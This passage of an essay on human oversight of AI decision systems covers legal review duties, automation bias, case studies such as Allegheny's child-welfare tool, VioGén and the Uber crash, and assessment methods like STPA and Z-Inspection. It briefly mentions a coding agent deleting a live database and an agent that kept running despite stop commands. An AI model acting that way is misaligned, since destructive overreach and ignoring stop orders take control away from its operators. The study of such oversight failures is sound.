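The older General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and its Article 22 generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The hospital's program would fall outside that rule as long as doctors made a real decision about each film.

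A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions in which state and local agencies use facial recognition. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also building rules for public-sector AI that include human review.

### The argument for a human reviewer

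The case for these duties has three premises.

1. The reviewer can detect the system's errors.
2. The reviewer has the time and authority to correct them.
3. The reviewer will do so.

If all three are true, review prevents much of the harm from the errors, but they have to be true together. Suppose a reviewer notices 80 per cent of errors, has the time and authority to correct 80 per cent of those, and corrects 80 per cent of the errors they are able to correct. The share of errors corrected is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The argument also assumes that the reviewer mostly leaves correct outputs alone, since, by the joint-error formula given earlier, correct outputs that the reviewer spoils can cancel out the corrections.

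The EU duties support the premises unevenly. They explicitly require deployers to grant authority and providers to make an override possible, but they do not mention time. A court could treat time as part of the "necessary support", in which case the hospital manager who halved the reading time would have broken the rule. But the manager could argue in defence that Article 26 also preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

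The evidence that reviewers can detect errors is weaker. The first trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed that training does not guarantee this ability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to set a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. An inspector could ask a doctor to define automation bias, but a correct answer would reveal little about whether the doctor avoids it at the end of a long shift.

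Whether reviewers act also depends on their experience with the system. Spatola reports experiments in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than tools that supported people's own reasoning. People who had come to rely on such a tool were then less able to spot its mistakes, even obvious ones. A reviewer who meets all three premises in the first week may therefore no longer meet them a year later.

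### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy texts, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automation, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rest on abilities that people mostly lack, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable.

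Rules against solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's data protection authority, for example, advises that a decision still counts as automated if a person has rubber-stamped it.

Giving people real discretion doesn't necessarily help either. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores meant to inform pretrial release decisions. But they frequently do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and studies have found that they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

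A judge who departs from a risk score is not necessarily mistaken, because the judge may properly consider things the score omits. The racial difference is harder to defend, because it suggests that discretion introduced a bias of its own. Green relies partly on experiments with lay people, who may be worse than professionals at recognising a bad prediction. The more recent studies of doctors described earlier support Green's pessimism about people's ability to catch errors, although some found that AI assistance improved results overall.

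Green's claim that oversight legitimises flawed systems is about the institutions that adopt them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because a score is useless if it must never change a sentence, and if it does change sentences, a better safeguard than discretion is needed.

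The reasoning is less circular than Green suggests. The court found that the score had made no difference in one case, but scores could still properly influence others. However, the ruling gave judges little help in deciding how much weight to give a score, and a judge may not notice the score's influence. Green argues more convincingly that if a court would not trust a tool without human oversight, it needs evidence that the oversight works.

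Green does not show that agencies would have rejected the tools if the agencies could not have promised human review. Some might have adopted them anyway, with less protection. The examples do show officials using oversight as a defence. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for its objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

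Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human review improves decisions. It would then have to make this justification public and get democratic approval before using the algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on those who choose the system, but someone would still have to deal with each case.

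### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

The best evidence against a purely pessimistic view comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score risk from 1 to 20. The county commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who concluded that using the tool was appropriate, subject to their recommendations.

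After the tool went into use, the county discovered that some database queries were giving it zeros instead of information about a family's history. Most scores were still correct or close to correct, but others were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, including some from before the tool arrived, and compared the scores that staff saw with recalculated ones.

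The tool marked the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory" investigations. Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. They declined in 34 per cent of all cases with this label, and in 43 per cent of those where the label was wrong according to the recalculated score.

Staff also compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The county accepted the family for services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range. The extra investigations therefore seem well chosen, although nobody could observe what an investigation would have found in the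 cases that staff declined.

Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones, so they had not simply ignored it. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases that the recalculated scores placed in the mandatory group, up from 58 per cent before. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that staff, unlike the judges whom Green describes, followed the tool's mandatory recommendations differently by race in a way that would have widened disparities.

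De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did well because they had the information from the call, could look up the correct family records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who join later may lack that experience. It may also have helped that the tool showed only a score, since an explanation might have discouraged staff from examining the records themselves.

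The finding covers only scores that were "wrong" in the sense that they differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. Staff could correct these mistakes because they had better data than the tool did. They also did not need to realise that a score was wrong, since they could reach a better decision just by giving more weight to what the caller had told them. The study does not show that they could recognise a bad prediction from correct data, which a reviewer needs to do when the model itself is at fault.

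The tool was not technically sound while it was receiving wrong data, so this was a system error that people partly contained rather than an interaction failure. Green acknowledges the result as an exception, but the county also illustrates Green's other complaint, because it defended the tool by arguing that staff discretion would leave few, if any, unintended harmful effects. The study gives that claim some support, but only for one kind of error and for staff who had learned the job without the tool.

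### Spain's VioGén system

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry introduced in 2007, appears to have had much less human correction. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers ask her standard questions, and the system estimates her risk of further violence. This estimate guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low.

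The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that officers accepted the system's rating about 95 per cent of the time. It also described a judicial review of the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. These figures predate VioGén 2, a revised version that the ministry introduced in 2025.

The figures do not establish that officers trusted the ratings blindly or that women died as a result. Officers who checked each rating carefully could also have accepted 95 per cent of them. Killings are very rare among the women assessed. The same newspaper counted 247 among about 814,000 reported victims, or roughly 1 in 3,300. Most women in the system have low or negligible ratings, so many killings would occur in those groups even if the ratings ranked risk fairly well.

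The acceptance rate also does not show whether the women whose ratings officers raised were the ones who needed more protection. A test like the one in Allegheny would compare officers' changes with later violence to see whether officers changed wrong ratings more often than right ones. Protection complicates this comparison because it may prevent further violence against a woman whose rating an officer correctly raised.

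The contrast with Allegheny is still concerning. A police officer taking a report late at night may have less time and less specialised experience than a trained hotline worker. VioGén is also a weaker example of a compliant system, because its well-known safeguards did not include an ethics review comparable to Allegheny's. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 criticised the lack of independent scrutiny.

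### The moral crumple zone

Giving someone a duty to supervise a system also gives others someone to blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for the failure of a complex system they had limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

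Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work and said that facial recognition had not failed. The technology's suppliers also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system misidentified people 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but argues that the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility because they had put such a system into use.

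On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her phone had distracted her, though she said she had been monitoring the car's dashboard.

The investigators also found serious faults at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control, and had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. It also did too little to prevent the inattention that long periods of monitoring tend to cause.

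Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The criminal case fits Elish's description, because only the person nearest to the crash faced punishment. Vasquez had no control over the software, the brakes or the number of people in the car. But she controlled where she looked, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she was not merely a scapegoat. The software also performed badly, so the crash resulted from both a system error and a failure of supervision.

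Cases like this support the reply that individual duties still matter. Blaming Uber for its decisions does not require excusing Vasquez for hers, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Duties can also change behaviour. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which making people socially accountable reduced automation bias. Never holding operators responsible would remove one of their reasons to stay alert.

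That reply justifies a duty only if the person could realistically have fulfilled it. A useful test is whether a competent person in the same job, with the same equipment, training and workload, could have been expected to prevent the harm. In the invented hospital, the halved reading time makes it unfair to blame the evening doctor alone. A doctor who had plenty of time and chose not to look would deserve much more of the blame, but the manager would still be responsible for checking that the arrangement worked.

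### Conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for judging whether people can fulfil an oversight duty. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to the outcome sense of compliance. The framework sets three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening, and the checks in the table apply these to the hospital.

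| Condition | What it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The signs of a problem reach overseers in time | Confirm that doctors can see the original film and the patient's symptoms before they sign |
| Information detection | Overseers notice those signs | Include films that the program wrongly cleared in a realistic exercise, and count how many doctors find the collapse |
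| Information interpretation | Overseers understand what the signs mean | Ask doctors to explain the suspicious marks they see, and compare their answers with a confirmed diagnosis |
| Oversight capability | Overseers have the skill, authority and willingness to act | Test doctors without the program, and find out what happened to those who overruled it |
| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action is possible in the circumstances | Time how long it takes to reject a result and arrange another scan on a busy evening |

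Each failure needs a different remedy. A doctor who never looks at the edge of the lung has a detection problem. One who sees the thin line of a collapsed lung but mistakes it for a fold of skin has an interpretation problem, and more reading time may do little to fix it. If doctors recognise the collapse but cannot get a second scan at night, neither training nor a better display will help.

Some of these checks can mislead. A hospital with few overrides may have an accurate program, inattentive doctors or doctors who are afraid to disagree with it. Only a comparison with the correct diagnoses can distinguish these explanations. Doctors may also pay more attention in an exercise than on an ordinary shift, so success would show that they can find errors, but not that they usually do.

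One person rarely has enough information to find every kind of problem. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into *real-time* checks on individual outputs, *systemic* checks on patterns across many cases, and *compliance* checks on whether the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. In one of their examples, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager can listen to an applicant whose recording is poor, but might see nothing wrong in any single interview even if the system scores a whole group lower, such as people whose first language is not English. A technician looks for those group differences.

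Allegheny shows why this division is useful in practice. Its staff made good decisions in many cases where the tool's score was wrong, but correcting individual cases did not fix the faulty data feed. Someone had to compare the tool's inputs with the original records and repair the feed.

Adding overseers can also create problems. Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring and found a risk that two people with formal oversight duties would each leave the work to the other. They also worked through examples for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the framework can help people find gaps in an oversight plan, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

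An organisation that finds a condition unmet can try to change the system, the staffing or the task. The hospital could restore the doctors' reading time or send evening films to another hospital. If no such change makes effective review possible, keeping a reviewer mainly provides someone to blame. The hospital should then stop using the program for that task unless it can show that the program is safe enough without review.

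## Assessment before deployment

It makes sense to look for interaction failures before launch, because a system that nobody can properly oversee may harm people before the organisation discovers the problem. Tests of the model alone will not find these failures. In Copenhagen, a test on recorded calls predicted the software's accuracy in live calls to within a percentage point, but it could not have shown how dispatchers would respond to the alerts. Other methods take account of users, either by having experts imagine what users will do or by observing them.

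### Z-Inspection

Zicari and colleagues use Z-Inspection to apply general ethical guidelines to a specific system in a specific setting. Outside experts work with the people who develop or deploy the system. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases of Z-Inspection and what the team learned from inspecting five systems.

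In the *set up* phase, the team checks for conflicts of interest, agrees what will happen to the results and chooses its experts. It also decides how much of the surrounding organisation to include. The Copenhagen team excluded Corti, which sold the software, but worked with the emergency service's researchers, who had commissioned it. Two of those researchers had also run the trial.

In the *assess* phase, the team writes scenarios that describe who uses the system, what each person wants and what happens at each step. In one Copenhagen scenario, a woman calls for help because her husband has collapsed. The dispatcher asks questions, an alert appears, and the dispatcher either acts on it or ignores it. The team also considered the ambulance crew and the patient's family, who might want to hold someone responsible if he died. Using these scenarios, the experts list problems in their own words,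 match them to the EU's principles and requirements, and check the owners' claims against the evidence.

In the *resolve* phase, the team makes recommendations and may plan later checks, because people can start to use a system in ways its engineers did not expect.

The scenarios are the main improvement over a checklist. A team that had to describe an evening at the invented hospital step by step would be more likely to ask how long the doctor had for each film than a team that only had to confirm that a procedure existed.

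The main drawback is that assessments take a lot of experts' time. Vetter and colleagues recommend teams of 10 to 20 people, and their example of an efficient team has 15, only one of whom represents end users. The experts were volunteers, which limited what they could do. For instance, they did not review any system's code. One inspection, of software that assessed lung damage in COVID-19 patients, involved over 40 experts, who raised more than 50 issues, and the team had to write a language-processing tool to find the duplicates.

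### What the inspection found in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues found that nobody had made clear whether the alert was advice or an instruction. If dispatchers were supposed to defer to it, the service should have told them. If they were free to dismiss it, they needed to know whether they would have to explain why, especially as they could be liable for ignoring a correct alert.

The team suspected that frequent false alerts had worn down dispatchers' attention, and wondered whether the alert, which appeared only on the screen, needed a sound. The published account describes dispatchers helping to design the alert in several workshops, but elsewhere describes them as having no involvement in the system's design. Both could be true if they influenced how the alert looked but not how often it appeared or what it required of them. Their actual role matters for the remedy, because the team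 suggested both that dispatchers might have designed an alert that was too easy to ignore and that the service should involve stakeholders more.

Dispatchers also could not see why an alert had appeared, so the team recommended adding explanations. Amann and colleagues then compared two scenarios on paper, one with explanations and one without. They argued that without an explanation a dispatcher can only obey or disregard the alert, so the software does not really support the decision. This claim is too strong, because a dispatcher could also ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The answer would usually be more informative than a list of the words that triggered the alert. The scenario with explanations was hypothetical, so the comparison does not show that explanations would have helped.

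The Copenhagen inspection does not show that Z-Inspection can predict disuse, because the alert was already in routine use and the team knew that the trial had found no clear benefit. The team's ideas about trust and fatigue were attempts to explain that result. Vetter and colleagues also acknowledge that their earlier inspections lacked specialists in human behaviour and human-machine interaction. This was a serious gap in Copenhagen, where the main puzzle was the dispatchers' behaviour.

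There is little sign that the inspection changed the alert. Amann and colleagues still described it as coming without an explanation in February 2022. Corti's chief technology officer, Lars Maaløe, had replied to the findings in December 2021, in a comment on DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU’s Trustworthy AI Guidelines in Practice*. He disputed several technical descriptions but conceded that the user experience "was not tested properly" to ensure that dispatchers responded. The stroke alert now being developed in the neighbouring region will show which words triggered it, as the inspectors had recommended for the cardiac arrest alert, but its developers could have thought of this independently.

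Vetter and colleagues say that getting owners to act on recommendations remains an open problem. They had more success with a tool for detecting skin cancer that was still at the design stage. Two experts disagreed about it, and the discussion led the developers to refine the tool's main goal. Owners may be more willing to change a design than a product already in service.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

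Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by dividing a system into parts and asking how each part could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, also covers accidents in which no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. When a real aircraft stops, pilots feel its nose dip slightly. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Adding the movement would remove the cause of the problem, which stronger pedals or retrained pilots would have left in place.

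System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is well suited to interaction failures, which by definition involve a technically sound system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it for finding harm that occurs when every process runs as designed.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four steps.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
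2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get.
3. Identify *unsafe control actions*, which are actions or omissions that could create a hazard.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

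### STPA on the cardiac arrest alert

The published facts about the Copenhagen alert are enough for a short illustration. One loss to prevent is the death of a patient whom prompt chest compressions could have saved. Another is harm to a different patient whose ambulance is late because the service sent it to a false alarm.

In the control structure, managers set the protocol, the training and the threshold for alerts. Dispatchers question callers, tell them to start compressions and send ambulances. The software monitors both sides of the call and alerts the dispatcher. Two kinds of feedback are missing. Ambulance crews have no structured way to tell dispatchers what they found, and dispatchers cannot see whether the software is running.

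The table shows how one control action, starting the response to a cardiac arrest, could become unsafe even though the dispatcher behaves reasonably.

| Type | Unsafe control action | How it could come about | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed action not taken | The dispatcher dismisses a correct alert | The caller mistakes the patient's gasps for breathing | Have the caller describe each breath |
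| Action taken wrongly | The dispatcher sends a full response to someone whose heart is beating | The dispatcher's questions trigger an alert, which seems to confirm a mistaken suspicion | Teach dispatchers that their own words can trigger alerts |
| Action taken too late | The dispatcher waits for an alert before acting | The software is down or slow, and the dispatcher takes its silence as reassurance | Show whether the software is running, and tell dispatchers never to wait for it |
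| Action stopped too soon | The dispatcher rules out an arrest and stops checking | The patient's heart stops later in the call | Repeat the check before the call ends |

The gasps in the first row are agonal breathing, which can occur when too little oxygen reaches the brain after the heart has stopped. Zicari and colleagues note that lay people can mistake it for normal breathing. A dispatcher could therefore ask again about breathing, as the protocol required, and still dismiss a correct alert. The software could not correct the mistake, because it ignored background noise, including gasps. Training dispatchers to follow the protocol would not remove this hazard.

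In the second row, the dispatcher sees two signs of a cardiac arrest that appear independent, but one has caused the other. Zicari and colleagues recognised that a dispatcher's questions could lead the software to classify a call as a cardiac arrest. An analyst tracing the feedback between dispatcher and software would have to consider this possibility.

The delay in the third row could be serious. An efficient emergency service should recognise an arrest within the first minute, but in the trial by Blomberg and colleagues, displayed alerts for confirmed arrests took 1.39 minutes on average. The times varied widely, and in the earlier test on recorded calls the median was 44 seconds. A dispatcher who waited for the alert would therefore be late in some calls even when the software was working, and in the trial it processed only about three-quarters of calls.

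The fourth row is also based on real calls. Some patients collapsed during the call. Others had no symptoms when the software raised the alert but were in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived. A dispatcher could therefore be right to dismiss an alert at first but still need to reconsider it later.

Analysts can treat managers as controllers too. At the invented hospital, setting the doctors' reading time is a control action. An analyst would ask when too little reading time would be hazardous, and one obvious answer is when doctors have to check films that the program has cleared. The ethics committee could then have required its own approval for any cut in reading time, without having to predict that a particular manager would make one.

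The same approach works for excessive delegation. An analyst at PocketOS could have listed every action that the coding agent's token allowed and asked what would happen if the agent took each one at the wrong time. Deleting the live database would have been on the list, and the analyst would not have needed to guess why the agent might do it.

### How far to trust the analysis

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Their claim should be discounted somewhat because they are promoting their own method, and a longer list of possible causes is not necessarily better. Staff at America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, provide more independent evidence. After learning STPA, they used it to find real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked in control system designs.

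*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine learning, describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. This and the claim of lower cost can both be true, because STPA could be cheaper than other full safety analyses and still cost far more than a checklist.

STPA does not show how often a hazard will occur. An analyst could have listed "the dispatcher ignores a correct alert" without knowing whether this would happen once a year or every day. The analysis also depends on what the analysts believe about users. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes adding a model of the human operator that includes assumptions about the person's knowledge and intentions. If those assumptions are wrong, the analysts may concentrate on the wrong hazards. The Copenhagen example also relies on hindsight, because only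 live use revealed the software's downtime.

### Usability validation for medical devices

In usability validation, a manufacturer watches people use a nearly finished device. The FDA's 2016 guidance, whose central framework remains in this year's revision, recommended testing the final design in realistic conditions with people who represent its intended users. It said participants should perform every *critical task*, one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. They should also get the same training as real users, and then wait long enough before the test to forget some of it.

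The guidance called for observers to record mistakes, difficulties and *close calls*, in which a user nearly makes a harmful mistake but recovers, and then to interview participants about why each problem had occurred. Observers could also ask about things that are hard to see, such as whether a participant had understood a warning. The manufacturer then had to decide whether a change to the design could reduce the remaining risk. The guidance set no maximum number of mistakes.

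Such a test is good for finding controls that people cannot operate. The Meta director whose agent kept running despite stop commands sent from a phone could have discovered the fault in minutes if a test had included stopping the agent. Testers could also have watched whether people assigned an invented illness gave a chatbot the details it needed.

Uncritical acceptance is harder to observe, partly because the tests are small. The FDA recommended at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is

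1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>.

A test with 15 randomly chosen users has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one person affected by a problem that affects one user in ten, but only a 14 per cent chance if the problem affects one in a hundred.

The system's accuracy makes the difficulty worse. Suppose 15 doctors each read 20 films that the invented hospital's program has cleared. Only 2 of every 866 cleared films show a collapsed lung, so there is about an even chance that none of the 300 films in the test shows one. In that case, the doctors could accept every result without looking and the testers would find nothing wrong. The testers therefore need to plant wrongly cleared films. But if they plant many, the doctors will learn to expect errors and look harder than they would on a normal evening.

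A test can't easily reproduce disuse either, because the testers have asked people to use the device. Dispatchers in Copenhagen each saw an average of about 40 alerts in 16 months, most of them false. Showing them that many in an afternoon would reveal more about their patience with a test than about how they would treat an occasional alert in real work.

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes scenarios that testers could use, involving an intensive care pump that adjusts a patient's insulin automatically. In one, the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar and alerts a nurse to take over. In another, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control than usual, and the pump does not detect this. That scenario ends well because a trained clinician, helped by the pump's explanation, spots the mistake. Testers should check whether real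 clinicians do so, because the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt it.

### DECIDE-AI and small live studies

The next step for a medical system, between laboratory tests and large trials, is often a small study in which staff use it with real patients. DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report from such studies.

DECIDE-AI calls for much more information about users than a report on accuracy would contain. Researchers should describe who the users were and how they learned to use the system, how much they used it, and whether they used it as intended. They should also report

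- changes in the way staff worked
- how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and whether the advice changed their minds
- how easy the system was to use, and how users' performance changed with experience
- errors by the system or its users, with their causes and possible effects on patients.

A study that followed this list should reveal disuse early. It would also give some information about uncritical acceptance, although researchers cannot tell careful users from inattentive ones by agreement figures alone. They also need to know which advice was wrong.

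Copenhagen had a good opportunity for such a study. Before the trial, dispatchers worked with the alerts in a month-long pilot, mainly so that most of them would see at least one. At the trial's average rate, the software would have flagged about 365 calls in that month. By a rough calculation, researchers could have checked the recordings to estimate how often dispatchers repeated the two questions, to within about five percentage points. They could have improved the training or the protocol before starting the 16-month trial. But the lead researcher was present to answer questions during the pilot, so dispatchers may have been more attentive than usual.

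The same month could not have shown whether the alerts helped patients, because only about four of the flagged calls would have involved a confirmed arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. Small live studies are much better at measuring what users do than how it affects patients.

DECIDE-AI is also a guideline for reporting, so it sets no standard that users' behaviour must meet. Researchers could follow it faithfully in a paper on a system that nobody used. The hospital would then have to notice the lack of use and decide not to buy the system.

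### Interactive evaluations

Developers usually evaluate general-purpose chatbots without users, by scoring the model's replies to a set of prompts, often one reply per prompt. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses harms that develop over repeated use. It proposes following whole conversations, measuring the effects on users over time, or both.

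Ibrahim and colleagues argue that tests of single replies mislead, partly because harm can build up from replies that are each acceptable. A homework chatbot might give a pupil a correct, clear solution every evening for a term. Each reply would score well, but the pupil might never have solved a problem alone. Some behaviour also appears only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models expressed emotion and selfhood more often later in a conversation than in the opening reply.

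Standard prompts also do not reflect differences in what users know and how they express themselves, even though these differences affect models' responses. A benchmark question written by a doctor includes the details a doctor considers important, which many participants in the Oxford chatbot trial left out.

Third, testers cannot tell how a reply affects people just by reading it. They can label an answer as overconfident, but only a study with human participants can show whether people believe it.

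Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that evaluators first establish why people use a system and how they divide the work with it. The same model might suggest edits while someone writes a report, or write the whole report alone. Testing the first use would reveal little about whether people delegate too much in the second. Evaluators should then measure changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as well as the quality of the finished work. Possible measures include how often users revise the system's output and whether they later follow its advice.

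Controlled studies with people can show cause and effect, but they are expensive, and most existing platforms support only a single session, which is usually too short for loss of skill to appear. Records of real conversations are more natural and can be very numerous, but companies often keep them private for commercial reasons and to protect users. Before a launch, these records exist only for earlier products. They also rarely show what the user did after closing the chat.

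### Why simulated users are not enough

A language model that plays the user can hold thousands of conversations cheaply. Ibrahim and colleagues think such simulations could be useful where a study might harm real participants, for example in research on chatbots and mental health. But they warn that simulated people can be unconvincing, and that models misrepresent marginalised groups and make their members seem too alike. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial also showed little variation, and their success did not reliably predict that of real participants.

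Simulation is even less suitable for studying tiredness or declining attention. A simulated doctor skims the last films of an evening only if a researcher programs it to, and the researcher would first need to know how much real doctors skim. The result would mostly reflect the researcher's assumption about skimming.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking simulations against experiments with people. Once an experiment has linked a particular model behaviour to an effect on users, developers can test for that behaviour without involving people each time. This is a sensible way to reduce costs, but the link may not hold for different users or a much more capable model, so someone would have to recheck it from time to time.

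Their paper proposes interactive evaluations but does not test whether they predict harm after release. Of the studies described earlier, the Oxford trial best supports the proposal, because it exposed a large problem that exam questions had missed. But the trial's participants were acting out invented illnesses, and nobody compared their choices with what they would do when they were ill themselves.

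### Matching methods to failures

The methods work best together. The invented hospital could begin with STPA, since a few people can do a basic version on paper. Testers would then use the resulting scenarios to choose which errors to plant in a usability test. After that, a small live study would show whether doctors still looked at cleared films during ordinary shifts. A full Z-Inspection would make more sense if the hospital were unsure whether to use the program at all, because the ethicists, lawyers and patients' representatives could challenge the program's purpose.

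In the table, "foresees" means experts can identify the failure as a possibility, and "observes" means researchers can see it happen. The last column covers evidence that a method's findings predict what happens in real use.

| Method | Disuse | Poor instructions | Excessive delegation | Uncritical acceptance | Loss of skill | Evidence of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model alone | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | **Evidence against:** good scores did not predict good results with users in Copenhagen or Oxford |
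| Simulated users | Misses | Observes an imitation | Observes an imitation | Observes an imitation | Misses | **Evidence against** in the Oxford trial |
| Z-Inspection | Foresees | Foresees | Foresees | Foresees | Foresees | **None known:** in Copenhagen the team already knew the trial result |
| STPA | Foresees | Foresees | Foresees | Foresees | Foresees | **Some** for design flaws in nuclear control systems; none known for users of AI |
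| Usability validation | Mostly misses | Observes | Observes, if delegation is a test task | Observes, if testers plant errors | Misses | **None known** for these failures in AI systems |
| Small live study reported under DECIDE-AI | Observes | Observes | Observes | Observes, if the right answers are known | Observes only if long enough | **None known**, although it records real use directly |
| Interactive evaluation with people | Observes, if use is optional | Observes | Observes | Observes | Observes only over months | **Indirect:** the Oxford trial found a problem that exam questions missed, but only with invented cases |

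## Assessment after deployment

An organisation can learn before launch what might go wrong, but it can only learn from routine use how often it does and whether the system leaves anyone better off.

### Outcome trials in routine practice

In an outcome trial, researchers randomly assign staff or patients to groups with or without a system in ordinary conditions, then compare what happens to people in each group. The trial measures the combined effect of disuse, misplaced trust and changed habits, so researchers don't have to predict them. TRICORDER, the stethoscope trial described earlier, used this design.

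Another example is the AI assistant that Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, first introduced in February 2024. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a later version in 16 of the clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*). The assistant runs on GPT-4o and reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, and clinicians can disregard its advice. The users were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

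The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who learned something from the AI with one patient could apply it to the next. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information, and the trial needed about one and a half times as many patients as it would have with individual assignment.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients in the trial. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officer had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those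 without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The AI's raw percentages are slightly worse, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but its adjusted odds ratio is better. Both can be correct. In an invented example, the AI reduces treatment failure by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where people are sicker, so its overall failure rate can still be higher.

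| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The combined figures make the AI look harmful because they mix its effect with the difference between the clinics. Adjusting for clinic, by comparing patients within each one, removes that difference.

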